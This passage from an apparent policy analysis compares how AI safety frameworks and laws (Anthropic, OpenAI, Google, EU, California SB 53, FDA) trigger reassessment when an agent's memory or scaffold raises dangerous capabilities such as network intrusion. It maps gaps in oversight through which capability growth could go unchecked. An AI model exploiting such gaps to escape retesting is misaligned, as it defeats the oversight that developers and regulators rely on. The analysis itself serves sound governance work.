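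All of this depends on access to the memories. Claude Code's notes stay on the user's machine and may contain secrets the user doesn't want to share. Lin, Wu and colleagues list privacy and consent to data retention among the basic requirements for agents that update themselves. The developer could ask users to run the tests locally and send back only the results, but this would spread the hazard tests more widely, and some users would refuse. Those who agree are not a random sample. The companies with the most sensitive servers may be the least likely to take part, so a clean result from 299 volunteers wouldn't show that the problem is rare among those companies.

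## What safety policies and regulators ask for after a change

Safety policies and laws require a developer to act when a specified event occurs, such as a model release, a date or a change to a product, so a change matters under them only if it counts as that event. None of them tells the developer to find the component that caused a gain and retest it. The rules on catastrophic risks mostly apply to the base model. Several of them don't cover notes that an agent writes for itself, because those notes belong to the deployed product.

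### Rules that wait for a new or stronger model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It presents evidence about each model's capabilities and behavior, describes the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

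Anthropic also commits to a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

The policy doesn't mention agent memory or scaffolds. A new release of Claude Code isn't a new model, so it wouldn't lead to a separate analysis, however much it improved the agent. Anthropic could cover the improvement in its next Risk Report, since it can include any evidence it considers relevant, but that report may be six months away. Weekly 3-point changes would use up the coding agent's 20-point margin long before then.

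If a Risk Report lists part of the scaffold as a safeguard, such as a prompt that asks the user to confirm a risky command, Anthropic must keep it or track and report any noteworthy change to it, usually in the next report.

Because Anthropic compares a new version with "all models" it has already analyzed, a small model's new version needs no separate analysis if it can break into networks almost as well as the company's strongest model, which has been analyzed. This makes sense if the small model ships with the same safeguards as the strongest one, but not if Anthropic gave it lighter safeguards because it used to be weak.

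An older version of Anthropic's policy came closer to covering scaffolds. From October 2024, Anthropic had to reassess a model after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that usually includes better prompting and tools. The interval had originally been three months, which Anthropic says pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had improved the results. The current version has no such trigger.

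Anthropic allows partial reassessment. The separate analysis covers how the new model changes earlier conclusions, and a Risk Report can treat similar models as a group if Anthropic justifies the grouping. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

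Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google commits to looking for them "throughout the model lifecycle" (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*). The April update added lower tracked capability levels in some domains. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that reaching a tracked level triggers a proportionate assessment before the model reaches a critical one. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, places the new levels below the critical ones for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

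A lower threshold that prompts a smaller assessment suits an agent that improves gradually, but the threshold applies to models. Version 3.0, from September 2025, provided for a new assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, and left the decisions to Google's governance bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) described those assessments as covering all of a model's capabilities, with an explicit decision on whether the risk was acceptable. Forty new notes wouldn't have triggered one, because they don't change the model version. Version 3.1 restructured the risk management section, so a developer should check the current wording before relying on the version 3.0 trigger.

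California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define how large a modification has to be, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must set their own criteria and explain them in a published framework. Because the Act defines a frontier model by its training, new notes or a new scaffold probably don't count as modifying one.

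Under SB 53, a large developer summarizes the assessments that its own framework calls for. The law doesn't prescribe any tests, so the company decides how much to retest after a modification.

### Rules that count how the model is used

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a wider scope. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. A Safeguards Report describes how OpenAI limits the risks of a deployment. Examples include significant new features that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable, small updates that produce unexpectedly large gains, and agents that substantially raise the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them.

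A scaffold release can clearly count under this wording, but memory is harder to classify. The coding agent's ability to save notes was probably a significant new feature when it was first added. The forty notes it saved later aren't a new or updated deployment in any ordinary sense, because nobody deploys anything when the model writes to a file. The framework has no rule for a deployment that changes by itself.

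The threshold condition also limits which changes lead to reassessment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, put Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. Astra has no higher cyber threshold to reach, so further gains in hacking ability wouldn't trigger reassessment of a new version unless they made the Safeguards Report out of date.

OpenAI tries to account in advance for later scaffold improvements. It evaluates models with the best available scaffolds and with safety refusals almost entirely removed, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from them. It also treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because scaffolds keep improving. Neither step can account for the login note, which didn't exist when the testers ran their evaluation.

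A deployment that falls under OpenAI's framework goes through the whole suite of automated evaluations, with no provision for a partial run. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, decides. After the evaluations, the group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask experts for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

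This is still the April 2025 version. OpenAI is revising it, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises, without giving a date, a framework that connects safeguards across training and deployment and better reflects the environments in which models operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new requirement for a safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to public release. Public release is the last stage, so a released agent that has been writing notes for months gets no further review of this kind. OpenAI monitors most deployments of its frontier models for harmful actions, but this wouldn't necessarily reveal an ability that nobody has used yet.

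The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models and sets two levels of reassessment. Companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, user access or affordances (what the model can do through its tools and permissions). They must repeat the full risk assessment, and update the model's report to the EU's AI Office, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

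The chapter's examples of such grounds include further training, access to more tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. Of the rules for frontier models, this one covers scaffold changes most directly. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the full assessment before the change reaches the market. Stored notes aren't among the examples, though a large enough gain from notes would arguably change the model's use.

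Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU and California rules, this update isn't needed if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

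OpenAI's list of grounds for updating a report is narrower than the Code's. It includes further training, serious incidents, and uses or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. The listed grounds are only examples, but they don't include extra tools or a scaffold that another company has built. The framework also has no separate test for a substantially modified model in California.

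Under its framework, OpenAI documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The Code also asks for these conditions. A developer could, but does not have to, name a condition such as "the agent's notes have added more than 10 points on the monitoring suite". That would bring memory within the rules by making its growth a ground for a full reassessment.

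The Code leaves room for something like a component retest at the lighter level, since the company decides what those evaluations contain. But once the company has grounds to update the report, it must do the full assessment. The company decides whether it has those grounds. The AI Office can ask for information or evaluate the model itself, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the underlying rules.

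### Rules that expect the system to keep learning

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, and these rules apply to the whole product. High-risk systems are AI systems for listed uses, such as hiring, exam grading or credit scoring, and AI safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, but one that a company uses to rank job applicants' code would be.

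The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition covers the system as a whole, so it applies equally to changes in the base model, scaffold or memory.

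Under the Act's exception for systems that keep learning, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also design these systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased output shapes the system's later input, as when an agent reads its own notes.

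For most listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and so decides whether a modification is substantial. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside certifier. A provider whose technical documentation the certifier reviews must report changes that could affect compliance, including ones it discovers later. The certifier can then require a new assessment or add a supplement to the existing certificate, which is the closest the Act comes to a partial reassessment.

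The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration already has a system of this type for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, make the changes it describes without seeking another authorization. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts.

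The description of modifications lists each planned change. For a device that detects strokes on brain scans, it might list retraining the device to give fewer false alarms and extending it to a second brand of scanner. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a modest number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Each change has to keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result, and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer makes the change. If a modified device fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

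The impact assessment compares the device with each modification to the unmodified device, and weighs the benefits and risks. It also covers how one modification affects another, and their combined effect. In the example, training on scans from the second scanner might undo some of the reduction in false alarms on the first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have no comparable requirement to examine interactions between changes.

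The FDA also asks whether a change will be the same on every device or will adapt each device to a particular hospital or patient. Site-specific changes are harder to test, because one hospital has far fewer stroke patients than all hospitals together, and a result at one site is weak evidence about another. Private memories in a coding agent are a more extreme case, because each folder of notes is in effect a separate site.

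The FDA's approach could suit a learning agent because the regulator approves a method of testing future changes, not each result. For the coding agent, a plan might allow the model to save up to 100 notes per repository about build steps and user preferences, but no logins or server addresses. Every month, testers would run the intrusion tasks on frozen copies from a sample of instances, using the current scaffold. If the upper end of the score's range reached the action line, the developer would restore the last copies that passed. The impact assessment would report what the notes add, both alone and together with each planned scaffold release.

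This would be difficult to carry over in full. "The model saves whatever it finds useful" is too vague to count as a specific modification, so the developer would have to restrict the notes, which would probably make them less helpful. The developer would also have to reverse the acceptance criteria for hazard tests, as with AgentAssay's verdicts. Testers can measure how well a medical device serves its one intended use, but a general agent's users may give it almost any task.

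### The rules side by side

| Text | Attaches to | What triggers reassessment | Do memory or scaffold changes count? | Partial reassessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Model | Every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No rule for either, except scaffold features listed as safeguards | Yes, by analyzing what changed or grouping similar models | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes the board and trust |
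| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Deployment | A new or updated deployment that could reach a threshold not yet addressed | Scaffold yes, if significant; no rule for growing memory | No partial run of the automated suite; deep dives are optional | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides |
| Google's framework, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Model | Reaching a tracked or critical level; in 3.0, a materially better version | Not under the 3.0 trigger | Yes, proportionate assessment at tracked levels | Google's governance bodies (3.0) |
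| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Model, including how systems use it | The case for accepting the risks no longer holds; usually also every six months | Tools and integrations yes; notes aren't among the examples | Only in the lighter evaluations | The company, with oversight by the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Whole system | A substantial modification | Yes, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance | A supplement to the certificate, where an outside body certifies | The provider or the outside body |
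| California's SB 53 | Model | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Probably not; the developer writes the test | The Act prescribes no tests | The developer |
| FDA change control plans | Whole device | A change outside the authorized plan | Any software change can count | Yes, the tests in the authorized protocol | The FDA authorizes the plan, and the manufacturer applies it |

### Who answers for gains from memory

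There are good reasons to attach rules to the model. Its developer holds the weights and can run one set of tests that serves every product built on them. A deployment's notes, however, may be on a machine the developer can't read. If testers use a strong scaffold, their result should also cover most of the weaker products that other people build.

The argument is weaker for memory than for scaffolds, because a tester can try the best scaffold now available but not the notes a team's agent has yet to write. OpenAI's description of evaluation results as a lower bound applies even more to memory, which grows without any release that would remind someone to check the result again.

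A developer that wants changes in an agent's memory to trigger retesting can say so in documents it already has to write. The Code lets it set triggers for lighter evaluations based on time or affordances. Under SB 53, a large developer could define a "substantial modification" to include a specified rise in its own agent's score, although the Act probably doesn't require that.

The larger gap is in products that combine one company's model with another company's scaffold and memory. Suppose a startup builds a coding agent that saves notes, using a model it reaches through an API. SB 53 and the Code place no duties on the startup because it doesn't train models. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and saving notes uses no training compute. The AI Act's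 rule on substantial modification doesn't apply either, since a coding agent usually isn't high-risk. The model's provider would have to act if it learned that the startup's product had materially raised the risk, but none of these rules requires the startup, which can see the notes, to retest.
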